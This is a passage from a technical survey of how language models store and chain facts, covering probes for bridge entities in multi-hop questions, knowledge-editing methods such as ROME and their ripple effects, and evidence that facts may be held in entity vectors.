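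Models can also fail to chain facts that are given in the prompt. In a later instalment of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu wrote prompts that gave three people's birth years, stated that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and asked for the birth year of one of the others. No model reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of text, scored about 50%, but most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. A model that cannot combine two facts in its prompt is unlikely to combine two facts stored in its weights, however well it stores them. Failures to chain stored facts in models of this size are therefore weaker evidence against modular entries than they first appear.

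### Traces of the bridge entity

Researchers cannot tell from a correct answer how the model found it, so they have looked inside pretrained models for signs of two separate steps. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya et al., 2024) was an early attempt, using LLaMA-2 and 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

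To test the first step, they compared this prompt with one about the singer of "Thriller". They multiplied the vector at the end of the song's title by the output matrix and checked whether the start of Stevie Wonder's name had a higher probability with "Superstition" than with "Thriller". In the best layer, it did for 71% of prompts in the model with 7 billion parameters and 78% in the one with 70 billion, where chance is 50%.

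For the second step, they nudged the vector x in the direction that most increases R(x), the log-probability of the bridge entity's name:

x̂ = x + α ∇R(x)

They then tested whether the model uses the bridge entity for a second lookup. If it does, very slightly strengthening its representation of that entity should bring its output closer to the one it gives for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". This happened for 64% of prompts in the smallest model and 61% in the largest. Larger models were therefore better at identifying the singer, but no better at using that result.

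Results varied widely between kinds of question, as in SOCRATES. Both tests succeeded for up to 46% of prompts in the smallest model, where chance is 25%, but the rate was much higher for a few kinds of question, such as those asking for the anthem of a country described by its president. The second test counts only the direction of change, so a nudge that hardly affects the output counts as much as one that changes the answer. It can therefore show that a two-step route exists but not that the route determines the model's answer, and Yang and colleagues claim only that the route exists.

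*Hopping Too Late*, which followed in 2024, examines two positions in questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". A model can identify John Lennon at the end of "Imagine", and it has to produce Yoko Ono at the end of the question. The two steps tended to happen at different positions and depths, which helps explain why feeding vectors from later layers back into earlier ones corrected many wrong answers.

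In 2025, Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a two-hop question. The researchers replaced the model's feed-forward layers with a substitute made of features, units that respond to recognisable things, and followed how the features influenced one another. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

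That replacement is strong evidence for a second lookup in this case. A learned link from Dallas to Austin could not produce Sacramento, so the network must have used the state it was given to retrieve the capital. But the tracing also showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, working alongside the one through Texas. A single correct answer can therefore come partly from composition and partly from association.

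### Answers with no visible intermediate step

Khandelwal and Pavlick found that the balance between these routes depends on the task. They multiplied the vectors at each layer of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by the output matrix and recorded how highly the intermediate answer ranked. They looked only at questions where the model answered both single steps and the whole chain correctly.

When the model had to give the Spanish for a word's antonym, the English antonym usually appeared first. For "bogus", "authentic" appeared before "auténtico". When the model had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director almost never appeared. Intermediate scores were uncommon. On a scale where 1 means that the intermediate answer ranks first, 82% of examples peaked either below 0.1 or at 0.5 or higher.

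The best predictor of the route was the geometry of the model's word vectors. For each task, the researchers looked for one fixed vector t that would turn any input into its final answer:

output vector of the answer ≈ input embedding + t

The trace of the intermediate answer was weaker in tasks that a single shift fitted better. Across 12 tasks, the fit accounted for 65% of the variation in the trace's strength (r² = 0.65), and other models gave similar results. With a different method of reading the vectors, the figure fell to 30%. Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that models treat a composed relation as a basic one if training has represented it well as a unit, and otherwise go through the intermediate step. The measure of fit may also partly reflect how similar the possible answers are, since one shift can land near all the birth years if their vectors are close together.

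The model may still have used the director as an intermediate step, even though this method did not detect one. In the small transformers, a bridge entity could be in a form that the upper layers used as a cue but could not turn into a name, and the method would miss it. The researchers therefore also took the vector where the antonym was most visible in a question about German and put it into a question about Spanish with a different starting word. The original answer lost most of its support, and the Spanish word for the transferred antonym gained some, as expected if the vector carried the antonym to a second step. But the German word for that antonym gained slightly more, so the vector must also have carried information about the translation. The effects were smaller for chains from products to companies, and smaller still where no intermediate answer had been visible.

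Accuracy was only weakly related to the route the model seemed to use (r² = 0.22). A model can thus answer a two-hop question about a film correctly without any sign that it used a stored fact about the director. Such answers are weak evidence about whether facts are reusable, because the model could produce them from one stored link between the film and the year.

### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

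Longer chains pose a further problem for the view that models look up one fact after another. If each step waits for the previous one, the final answer should appear last. *Layer-Order Inversion* tested this on questions with up to four hops in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and Llama 3 8B, by copying vectors into a second prompt that made the model describe them. On four-hop questions in Llama, the final answer first became readable at the end of the question in layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge entity became readable at the subject's name in layer 5.6. Among questions for which both were readable, the answer appeared before the first bridge entity in 37% of those with two hops, 46% with three and 70% with four.

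If attention selects among many recalled candidates, as the paper proposes, the candidates can come from several positions. The subject's name triggers recall of facts about the subject, and the wording at the end of the question triggers recall of plausible final answers. On this account, moving late vectors into earlier layers helps because it strengthens candidates that were too weak, not because it lets a delayed second step begin.

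Some of the early answers may be artefacts, though, because vectors from the lowest layers often produce common names of countries or cities by accident. After a filter removed the 90% of readings least related to the questions, the answer and the first bridge entity in Llama's four-hop questions appeared at almost the same depth on average, at layers 5.8 and 5.9 respectively. In GPT-J, the bridge entity appeared before the answer on average, as expected, even without the filter, at layer 5.4 compared with 9.5.

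An early answer may also be just a guess. If a question asks for the official language of a country, "English" is a good candidate before the model has retrieved any facts. The researchers tested whether the early answers mattered by disturbing them. In GPT-J, disturbing the lower layers at the end of the question did more damage than disturbing them at the subject's name. In Llama, the stronger model, it did much less. The early answers seem to matter most when a model is poor at chaining facts properly.

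The scores also point to shortcuts. When Llama knew every individual fact, it answered 59% of two-hop questions, 41% of three-hop questions and 41% of four-hop questions. If each hop after the first had succeeded independently 59% of the time, it would have answered about 35% of the three-hop questions and 21% of the four-hop ones. It is also odd that an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 did so much better on three-hop questions than Claude Opus 4, which scored 7% on Greenblatt's, even allowing for the difference in scoring. The dataset does not control for whether the first entity and the answer appeared together in training, so many of the successes may have come from association.

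*Layer-Order Inversion* is therefore good evidence that models do not always work through a question in strict order, but weaker evidence about what happens when they do combine facts. An answer that is readable in an early layer can still depend on the bridge entity if the bridge entity appears in a later layer and determines which candidate the model outputs.

### Direct links, extra copies and real reuse

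A model could answer two-hop questions without modular entries by learning a direct link from the first entity to the answer. Several results make this unlikely for at least some correct answers. The documents used to build SOCRATES never mention the first entity and the answer together, and the check on OLMo covers all of the model's training data. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Sacramento" when its question was still about Dallas. The experiment on Nadia's favourite programming language used invented facts, so no text could have linked her directly to the language's creator.

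These results are also evidence against a weaker kind of association, in which the model learns a link for each category of entity instead of each individual. For example, a model might give the French anthem for any university whose vector contains something associated with France. To do this, it would have to represent the country and use that representation to retrieve the anthem. This is still a two-step lookup, and it would use the same stored fact about the anthem for every university in France.

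It is much harder to rule out that a model stores extra copies of a fact, one for direct questions and another in later layers for multi-hop questions. Tests that only score answers can't distinguish these copies from a single shared entry. Swapping Texas for California does not help, because the capitals that the model then retrieves could also be second copies. The experiments on storage in small transformers and the one on early and late layers in OLMo 7B suggest that such copies are common. Gemini 3 Pro's three-hop scores might require a third set of copies, unless the model can use the same layers for more than one step.

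A model can store extra copies of a fact and still reuse it if learning the fact in one setting is enough to make it available in the others. Questions with a country as the bridge entity come close to meeting this standard, since the best models of 2024 could combine most of the facts they knew with first entities that had never appeared near the answer. Questions with a year as the bridge entity do not come close, since GPT-4o failed on about 94% of the combinations even though it knew who had won each prize and when each person was born. If these facts were modular entries in the full sense, the type of bridge entity should not matter once the model knew both facts.

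The higher scores of newer models show that this unevenness is not a fixed limit of transformers, but the improvement could have come from more copies of each fact, better routes to the same entries, or a more consistent format for bridge entities. The scores also can't show whether several copies of a fact would change together, because all the copies give the same answer until someone changes the fact.

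## Does rewriting one stored fact change what follows from it?

Changing a fact can show whether a model has one shared entry for it or several copies. If a single entry holds the Space Needle's location, changing it to "Paris" should change every answer that depends on the location, including which country the tower is in. If the model has several copies and an edit changes only one, answers that use the other copies should still be based on Seattle.

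Success is more informative than failure, though. If a small change in one place altered all the consequences, that would be strong evidence for a shared entry. If it didn't, the model might have other copies of the fact, but the edit might also have damaged the network or written the new answer in a form that other computations can't use.

### Writing a new value for an existing key

Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to test their idea that the middle feed-forward layers store facts about a subject. It changes the value matrix of one layer. A key in this method is the whole list of coefficients, f(x · Kᵀ), that the layer computes at the last token of the subject's name, rather than a single row of K. The update is:

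Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

- W is the layer's value matrix before the edit (the matrix V from the key-value formula, transposed), and Ŵ is the matrix after it.
- k\* is the subject's key, averaged over 50 short random texts that end with the name.
- v\* is the output that the layer should now return for that key.
- C records how keys from a sample of Wikipedia text are distributed. Its inverse steers the change away from directions that many keys share.
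- Λ is the gap between the new output and the old one, Wk\*, rescaled so that Ŵk\* equals v\* exactly.

Any other key k receives a fraction s of the same change:

Ŵk = Wk + s (v\* − Wk\*), where s = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

If we ignore C and assume all keys have the same length, s is the cosine similarity between the two keys. A rewording whose key has a similarity of 0.8 then gets 80% of the change. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that in GPT-J, the similarity between a subject's keys in original and rephrased prompts fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25. Edits to higher layers also carried over less well to new wordings.

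To choose v\*, ROME searches for an output that makes the model output "Paris" after a prompt about the Space Needle's location. A second term in the search objective keeps the model's continuation of "The Space Needle is a" the same, so that the model still describes it as a tower. The search does not require later layers to be able to retrieve the country that Paris is in.

### One edit and four questions

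Suppose ROME has edited a model to place the Space Needle in Paris. A paraphrase such as "Where can visitors find the Space Needle?" contains the name, so the layer receives a similar key and should return the new value. In tests, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the original one for 96.4% of paraphrases. For prompts about similar subjects, it still gave the correct answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned one layer on the same facts instead, the scores were 87.9% and 40.4%. ROME's new entry therefore works for many wordings without affecting other subjects much. However, these tests hardly vary the task, so they don't show whether the edit would reach the task-specific parameters that Elhelo and colleagues found for multiple choice.

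A reversed question, such as which landmark Seattle is famous for, uses a different key. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that a ROME edit doesn't change the answer to the reversed question, and that changing both directions takes two edits. An ordinary key-value store would behave the same way, as the table of Ana and Ben showed.

A two-hop question can use the edited fact in either hop. "In which country is the Space Needle?" uses it in the first. The name supplies the key, and the answer "France" depends on whether later layers can use v\* to retrieve the country. "In which city is the tower built for the 1962 World's Fair?" uses it in the second. The question never names the Space Needle, so the edited layer may never receive its key, because the model may identify the tower only in a higher layer, after the edited layer has run.

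### RippleEdits and MQuAKE

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark of 4,000 edits that tests such consequences. It scores only the edits that succeeded on the direct question. The table uses the paper's example of giving the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The scores are for ROME on GPT-2 XL, averaged over three groups of facts.

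| Test | Expected result in the example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Carminowe's siblings include Prince | 26.5% |
| Edited fact as first step | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's | 37.9% |
| Edited fact as second step | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe | 37.7% |
| Other facts about the subject | Prince's mother stays the same | 37.6% |

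The last row makes the others hard to interpret. The models had answered these questions correctly before the edit, so ROME damaged their recall of most facts about the same subjects. When Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures, GPT-2 had given the old answer in only 27% of them. In the rest, it avoided answering or gave a wrong or irrelevant answer. If separate copies of the facts had remained intact, GPT-2 should have given the old answer more often. The sample probably understates how often it did, though, because for facts such as Prince's mother the old answer is correct and can't count as a failure.

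In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested edits with multi-hop questions, which chain two to four facts, such as who is married to the British Prime Minister after a change of Prime Minister. After ROME had edited GPT-J, the model recalled 88.3% of the new facts directly. Its accuracy on the multi-hop questions was 7.4%, compared with 40.5% on the original questions before editing.

The edited model's score should be compared with the unedited model's 40.5% rather than with 100%, since the unedited model failed on most questions even though it knew every fact they required. The drop is still large, and it persisted when the models wrote out a chain of thought, with the edited model scoring 19.9% and the original 39.5%. Writing out the steps removes the need to chain facts inside the network, so the remaining gap must have another cause. The model may have failed to recall the new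 fact partway through its reasoning, or the edit may have damaged the model.

### Where tracing finds a fact and where an edit works

Meng and colleagues had chosen which layer to edit by causal tracing, which restores parts of a damaged run to find where the model carries the information it needs. If editing replaces a stored fact, it should work best at the layer where tracing finds that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this for 652 facts in GPT-J. They measured how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability each edit achieved:

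rewrite score = (P(after) − P(before)) / (1 − P(before))

At layer 6, the usual place for ROME edits in this model, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (correlation of −0.13). Across the tested layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

That comparison is less striking than it looks, because ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last. Most of the variation probably comes from failed edits at that one layer, which leaves little for tracing to explain. But they also tried other methods and tasks, such as erasing a fact. In those experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

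They suggest that an edit can override information that other layers have written. This is plausible because each layer adds to a running sum, so a strong enough signal for "Paris" can outweigh "Seattle" wherever it enters. A successful edit at layer 6 is therefore poor evidence that the original fact was there. Tracing may still be right about where information is carried, and facts may still have particular locations. But "rewriting" may be a misleading word for what ROME does, because the old entry could still be in the weights. He and colleagues found the original answer among the ten most likely tokens after 46% of edits, though it might often rank there just because it is the right kind of answer.

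### Copies at several depths

Hase and colleagues tested direct questions, but the depth of the edit matters far more for two-hop questions. He and colleagues used ROME to edit GPT-J at different layers and separated questions that needed the edited fact in the first hop from those that needed it in the second. The last column gives the share of prompts about similar subjects for which the model still preferred the correct answer.

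| Layers edited | Edited fact first | Edited fact second | Similar subjects unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 76.3% |
| 10 | 22.5% | 6.7% | 69.3% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 8.9% | 65.6% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 65.6% |
| 5, 10 and 20 | 27.9% | 12.5% | 50.8% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% | 17.0% |

Edits in late layers also failed on many rephrased direct questions, which hides part of the pattern. If we divide each two-hop score by the model's accuracy on the rephrased edited fact, a fact edited in layer 5 works about 31% of the time as the first step and 5% as the second. For a fact edited in layer 20, the figures are 10% and 36%. This reversal is good evidence that the two steps use facts at different depths, as in the experiments on early and late storage in OLMo.

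The six-layer result is weaker evidence for storing extra copies than it appears. When the edited fact comes second, the correct answer is the new object, so a model that outputs "Paris" too readily will get such questions right without chaining the two facts. This model preferred the new answer for 83% of similar subjects. That tendency can't be the whole explanation, because an edit to five layers spread to other subjects just as much and scored only 25.3%. When the edited fact came first, the extra copies did not help at all.

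*ACE* (2025) also criticizes earlier editing methods for leaving out deeper layers. It edits both query layers and the value layers they activate. In GPT-J the query layers are mostly in the middle of the network, but in Qwen3-8B they lie deeper and partly overlap with the value layers. Their positions also shift with the subject matter, so no fixed pair of layers would suit every fact.

### Writing an entity instead of a word

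Shi separates the same two kinds of question in newer models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One editing method is ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact and six paraphrases, which changes every layer. The other is AlphaEdit, from the same family as ROME. It writes to early feed-forward layers at the subject's name, under a constraint that protects other facts. The ranges cover three models.

| Method | Edited fact first | Edited fact second | Same relation, other subjects: facts kept |
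|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 30% | 81–89% | 26–42% |
| AlphaEdit | 46–53% | 2–12% | at least 93% |

The unedited models answered 51–54% of the original versions of the questions in the first column. An early edit can therefore serve as a first step almost as well as an unedited fact, but is nearly useless as a second step. Fine-tuning shows the opposite pattern, although some of its success in the second column may again come from producing the new answer too readily.

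Fine-tuning does badly when the edited fact comes first, apparently because the model often still represents the old fact as it reads the question. Suppose a person's citizenship changes to Japanese and the question asks for the head of state of that person's country. After fine-tuning, the models could name the new country almost every time. But in Qwen2.5-7B, Shi found that the vector at the end of the phrase describing the country was closer to the new country than to the old one in only 38% of questions, up from 23% before the edit. Replacing that vector with the one the original model forms when reading the new country's name, with no other change, raised accuracy from 21–28% to 54–55% for the methods Shi compared.

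Shi's own method, LEGIBLE, trains the model to form this vector itself, using the matching term that had improved chaining on the benchmark of fictional people. Models edited this way correctly answered 62–71% of the questions in which the edited fact came first, more than the unedited models did with their original facts. Both scored lower under a stricter scoring rule, but the edited models still did better. The method used no two-hop questions in training, and it worked as well on the three-quarters of test questions whose description of the bridge entity had not appeared in training.

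This is good evidence that the second, unedited fact is reusable. The model already stored Japan's head of state, and it could use that fact for a person it had never associated with Japan. It is weaker evidence that the edited fact has a single entry, because LEGIBLE adjusts weights in every layer and may store the new citizenship in several of them.

### Edits in both directions

Reversed questions have proved harder to fix with a single edit. Kim and colleagues describe the reversal curse as a problem for all editing algorithms. They link consistent editing to the bilinear structure they found in models that had learned to reverse facts. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier test, BAKE, which showed that an editor can change the forward link and leave the reverse unchanged. A companion method, BIRD, adds training objectives for both directions.

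The same 2026 paper proposes Multi-View Edit for diffusion language models. It distinguishes a reverse link that the architecture could support from one that the reversed question actually activates. The reversed question may not activate an update fitted to only one key, so Multi-View Edit constructs keys from both ends of the statement and installs them together. *ChainEdit* (2025) addresses logical consequences more generally, using rules to spread an edit to connected facts. Such methods may make a model's answers consistent, but if the editor has to write the consequences too, the consistency comes from the editor and is weak evidence about whether the model had a shared entry.

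### New facts in the prompt

Cohen and colleagues tested a simple alternative that leaves the weights unchanged. They began the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact, then asked about its consequences. On average over RippleEdits, this scored 29 points higher than ROME in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and more than 10 points higher in GPT-NeoX. The models could evidently work out many of the consequences when given the new fact as text.

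Prompting did not always do better than editing. On questions that used a recent fact as the first step, GPT-NeoX scored 54.3% with ROME and 29.0% with the prompt. GPT-3, which received new facts only in the prompt, scored 31–33% on logical generalisation for recent and popular facts, and it declined to answer 49% of a sample of these questions. Some failures to draw the right consequences therefore have nothing to do with how a model stores facts.

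Zhong and colleagues also proposed MeLLo, which keeps all edits as sentences in an external memory. The model splits a question into steps, answers each one, and checks the answer against the most relevant stored edit. GPT-J scored 38.9% on their multi-hop questions this way, about twice its score with ROME and a chain of thought. The memory is a single source of truth because the model checks the same sentence for every question that involves an edited fact. But the model has to find that sentence, and GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 52.1% to 30.9% when the memory held the edits for 3,000 test cases instead of one.

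### Is the editing method at fault?

The editing method probably caused much of the failure reported in 2023. ROME damaged facts it should have left alone, and its objective rewarded producing a new word more than representing a new entity. The models also had trouble chaining facts they already stored, so we often can't attribute a failed two-hop question to the edit. Shi's results strengthen the objection, because writing the same fact in a different way more than doubled the number of consequences that followed.

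The editing method cannot explain everything. ROME edits worked better for first steps when made in an early layer and for second steps when made in a late one. The procedure was the same in both layers, so the difference must come from how the network uses them. AlphaEdit did little damage to other facts but still failed when the edited fact came second. These results are evidence against a single physical entry that serves every step, but the network could still hold several copies of a fact that ordinary training would update together.

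An editing method that changes only one place in a model also cannot test whether such copies are connected. To test that, researchers would need to train a model on ordinary text that states the new fact in one form and role, then check whether the old answer disappears in the others. Shi's fine-tuning comes closest to this test, and there, changing what the model said did not reliably change what its later computations used.

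## Could facts be held in the representation of the entity instead?

Shi's edits worked best when they changed the model's vector for an entity, because the model could then often supply the next fact in the chain. One possible reason is that, as the geometric view holds, the vector already contains the entity's attributes and the feed-forward layer only selects the one asked for.

Mathematical models of key-value storage often assume that entity vectors contain no facts about the entities. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) describes a linear associative memory as a trainable matrix that links fixed input vectors to fixed output vectors. If the vectors are random, Ana's vector only identifies her, and the matrix stores all the model's facts about her. Ravfogel and colleagues examined what happens when training can change the vectors too.

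### Reading a spouse out of Ana's vector

In this construction, each entity has a short code made of 1s and −1s. A subject's vector has one block for each relation, and the block contains the code of the answer. The vector is therefore a sum of attribute vectors, each zero outside its own block.

Suppose there are two relations, spouse (number 1) and birthplace (number 2). Ana's spouse is Ben, whose code is (1, −1), and her birthplace is Rome, whose code is (−1, 1). Her vector is (1, −1, −1, 1, 0), with the last entry reserved for the relation. The vector for "spouse" is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). Attention adds the two vectors, so the feed-forward layer receives (1, −1, −1, 1, 1).

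The layer then calculates a penalty for each block. For relation j and block b, the penalty is:

penalty = 2 × |j − b|

Every number z in the block passes through a gate:

output = ReLU(z − penalty) − ReLU(−z − penalty)

With no penalty, the gate returns z. Because z is always 1 or −1, a penalty of 2 or more makes the inputs to both ReLUs negative, so the gate returns 0.

| Block of Ana's vector | Contents | Penalty when the question is "spouse" | Output |
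|---|---|---|---|
| 1, spouse | (1, −1), Ben | 0 | (1, −1) |
| 2, birthplace | (−1, 1), Rome | 2 | (0, 0) |

The layer adds up the outputs and gets (1, −1), the code for Ben. None of its weights refer to Ana, Ben or Rome, so it would work equally well for any other person.

The codes have to be long enough for the network to tell entities apart. For N entities, 6 log₂ N numbers are enough, so with R relations the whole vector needs this many dimensions:

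d = 6R log₂ N + 1

The next table compares this with a plain key-value table for eight relations.

| Subjects | Rows in a key-value table | Dimensions of a subject's vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 32,768 | 577 |
| 1,048,576 | 8,388,608 | 961 |

With 256 times as many subjects, the vector is less than twice as long. The selecting layer grows at the same slow rate.

The facts still take up space. Together, the vectors of 4,096 subjects contain about 2.4 million numbers, and the model has about as many parameters in total as a network with a key-value layer. The construction has moved the facts into the embedding table, where the model finds a row by its token. This is also a lookup, with a name as the key and all of the entity's attributes as the value. It takes less compute because the model fetches a single row, whereas a feed-forward layer compares its input with every key.

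### What small networks learn

To test whether training produces this structure, Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. With 16 relations, the networks needed 128-dimensional vectors to learn every fact. When the researchers froze the subject vectors at random values, so that the facts had to be stored elsewhere, the networks needed 512 dimensions.

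The learned vectors had the predicted structure. A separate linear formula for each relation recovered the answers from them almost perfectly, even for subjects not used to fit the formula. When the researchers altered the part of a vector that encoded one attribute, the network gave the new answer for that relation and largely kept its answers for the others.

They then replaced all the facts with new random ones, froze the network and swapped in new subject vectors, calculated to encode the new facts in the old format. The frozen network answered many questions about the new facts correctly. The Stanford group had instead changed a transformer's facts by swapping its feed-forward layer.

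The errors also fit this account. When vectors are too short, the blocks have to overlap, so the selector should sometimes return the wrong attribute of the right subject, such as Ana's birthplace instead of her spouse. A network with 48 dimensions answered 59% of questions correctly, and 84% of its errors were of this kind, compared with 39% in a network with frozen vectors and similar accuracy.

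These experiments are strong evidence that training can put facts in entity vectors, but the set-up favours that outcome. At 128 dimensions, the feed-forward layer had about 131,000 weights and the input embedding table about 524,000, whereas most of the parameters in a typical large transformer are in the layers. Each entity was also a single token, so it had its own vector from the start.

### Why the second hop is expensive

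Given Ana's vector and "spouse", the selector returns Ben's code, which identifies him but does not include his birthplace. His full vector is in the embedding table, which an ordinary transformer reads only for input tokens, so after one hop the network has none of his attributes to select from.

Ravfogel and colleagues compare different ways of answering a question with k hops. The table leaves out constant factors.

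| Method | Layers | Dimensions of a vector | Width of the feed-forward layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A key-value table in every layer | k | k + log N + log R | N × R |
| All k-hop answers in the subject's vector | k | Rᵏ log N + k | Rᵏ log N |
| A written chain of thought | 1 | R log N + k | R log N |

In the second method, Ana's vector contains the answer to every sequence of k relations, and each layer discards the answers that the next relation rules out. With eight relations, there are 64 two-hop answers for each person and 4,096 four-hop answers. If there are 4,096 people, each answer takes 12 bits, so the vector needs about 770 numbers for two hops and more than 49,000 for four. The key-value table avoids this growth, but it needs 32,768 rows in each layer.

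Writing out the intermediate step avoids both problems, because the model can look up Ben's full vector in the embedding table. About 120 dimensions and one layer are then enough for four hops.

The researchers also prove a lower bound. When there are far more subjects than possible chains, a network without a chain of thought needs larger vectors or more weights to handle extra hops. They acknowledge that the bound may be loose for vectors of intermediate size.

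In experiments with 2,048 subjects and 256 dimensions, trained networks that wrote out the steps were almost perfect for up to four hops and 16 relations. Without written steps, accuracy fell sharply as hops and relations increased. However, these networks had only one layer, while both constructions without written steps use k layers. The drop in accuracy may therefore come from having too few layers as much as from too little room in the vectors.

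### Attributes in pretrained models

Ravfogel and colleagues looked for the same structure in five real language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each relation, they trained a linear probe to predict the answer's output vector from the vector at the last token of the subject's name. They tested each probe on subjects it had not seen.

For people, the mean reciprocal rank of the right answer was 0.44 at the embeddings and 0.69 in the best layer, which was usually in the second half of the network. On a separate set of facts that the models had been shown to recall, the probe's first choice was correct 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for always giving the most common answer. Accuracy was about 85% for the languages a person speaks and about 30% to 40% for places of birth.

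A probe can partly predict a person's language from the name, as with the athletes' sports, so some of this success may not involve stored facts. The improvement from layer to layer is better evidence because it suggests that the network adds information about the subject. But the probes show only that the information is present, and Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether pretrained models use it.

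*Relation Before Entity* (2026) provides some evidence about the selection step. In prompts such as "The capital of France is", information about the relation begins to control the output at the final position in the middle layers, while information about the entity does so there only in late layers. This order would be expected if the relation sets a selector that then picks out the attribute, but a key-value table that receives the relation first and the entity later could also produce it.

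### Memorising a graph one edge at a time

In the experiments with random facts, a subject's vector only had to hold the facts given about that subject in training. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* that vectors can also reflect connections between entities that never appeared together.

In one experiment, transformers were trained on a graph in which many separate paths of equal length lead out from one central node. The models learned each edge separately, in both directions, by predicting a neighbour of a given node. For 75% of the paths, they also learned to name the first node after the centre when given the last one. They were tested on the same task with the remaining paths.

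The models reached up to 100% accuracy on these unseen paths. The largest graphs had about 50,000 nodes, and paths were six to ten hops long. Mamba, a different kind of sequence model, succeeded too.

This is hard to explain if the model stores each edge as a separate association. It would have to trace the path back from the last node to the first, one lookup at a time, without writing any of the steps. Training gives feedback only on the final answer, so a chain that is mostly right is scored the same as one that is entirely wrong. The time needed to find the right chain should therefore grow exponentially with its length. When the researchers froze the node vectors, which forces the model to use a lookup table, it did fail.

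When the vectors could change, nodes on the same path moved close together. The difference shows in how each kind of memory scores a link between nodes u and v, where Φ(u) is the vector for u:

associative memory: score = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

geometric memory: score = Φ(u) · Φ(v)

In associative memory, W contains the links and the vectors are arbitrary, whereas in geometric memory the positions of the vectors contain the links. With geometric memory, the model can solve the path task in one step, however long the path is, by choosing the neighbour of the centre whose vector is closest to that of the last node.

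The clustering appeared even in models trained only on single edges. Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested several possible explanations and found none sufficient. The models were large enough to store a lookup table. On small graphs, they could learn one in two training steps, whereas the geometry took about 100. The table also needs no more space than the geometry, or at most about twice as much.

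They trace the geometry to a tendency to keep the broadest patterns in a graph. Let A be a matrix with a 1 for every pair of linked nodes. Its ℓ-th power, A^ℓ, gives the number of ℓ-step routes between nodes, and each eigenvalue λ of A becomes λ^ℓ. A pattern with an eigenvalue of 2 is twice as strong as one with an eigenvalue of 1 over one step, but 1,024 times as strong over ten. Vectors that keep mainly the strongest patterns therefore also encode how close nodes are when they are many steps apart. In a very simple two-layer network, training kept mainly these patterns even without a size limit. The researchers do not know why this happens, or what determines whether deeper networks use geometry or lookup.

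Geometric memory makes a task easy when closeness in the graph determines the answer, as in finding a path. It is less clear that it helps with "Where was Ana's spouse born?". The graph has only one kind of link, and closeness could show that Ana is connected to Oslo without showing whether she, her spouse or her employer comes from there. Noroozizadeh and colleagues also expect geometric memory to be less precise and say it may produce false associations. They tested small and mid-sized models on symbols, and they do not claim that the result applies to natural language.

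### One adapter per film

If related entities have overlapping representations, training a model on one might help it with another. In *A Storage-Retrieval Gap in Parametric Knowledge Graph Memory*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate adapter for each of 150 films. An adapter is a small set of weight changes added to a frozen model, which in this study had 2 billion parameters.

The model initially knew almost nothing about these films. Using a film's own adapter raised the model's accuracy on new questions about single-valued attributes, such as the director, from 0.7% to 25.0%. For 30 of the films, the researchers also tried adapters from other films.

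| Adapter | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 1.7% |
| The film's own | 30.0% |
| The film most similar to the question | 1.7% |
| The film with the most similar adapter weights | 1.7% |

Adapters for similar films had somewhat similar weights (a correlation of 0.33), and the search often found related films, but those films' adapters did not help at all.

Pulici and colleagues offer two explanations that their data cannot separate. One is that related films rarely share the answer, so even perfect transfer would not reveal who directed a particular film. The other is that each adapter stores its facts in a part of weight space that questions about another film do not activate. They would need many pairs of films with the same answer to tell these explanations apart.

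The first explanation seems sufficient. An adapter trained on one film wasn't trained on another film's director, so it should fail on that question under any theory of storage. The adapters also changed the attention and feed-forward matrices but not the embedding table, so the facts had to go into the layers. The experiment therefore confirms that a small change to the layers can store facts about one entity, but it provides little evidence about where ordinary training stores them. It also doesn't show whether such facts can be combined. The researchers tried merging adapters for two-hop questions, but the model failed even with both films' facts in its prompt, because those facts often didn't include the answer.

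### Layers that write and layers that select

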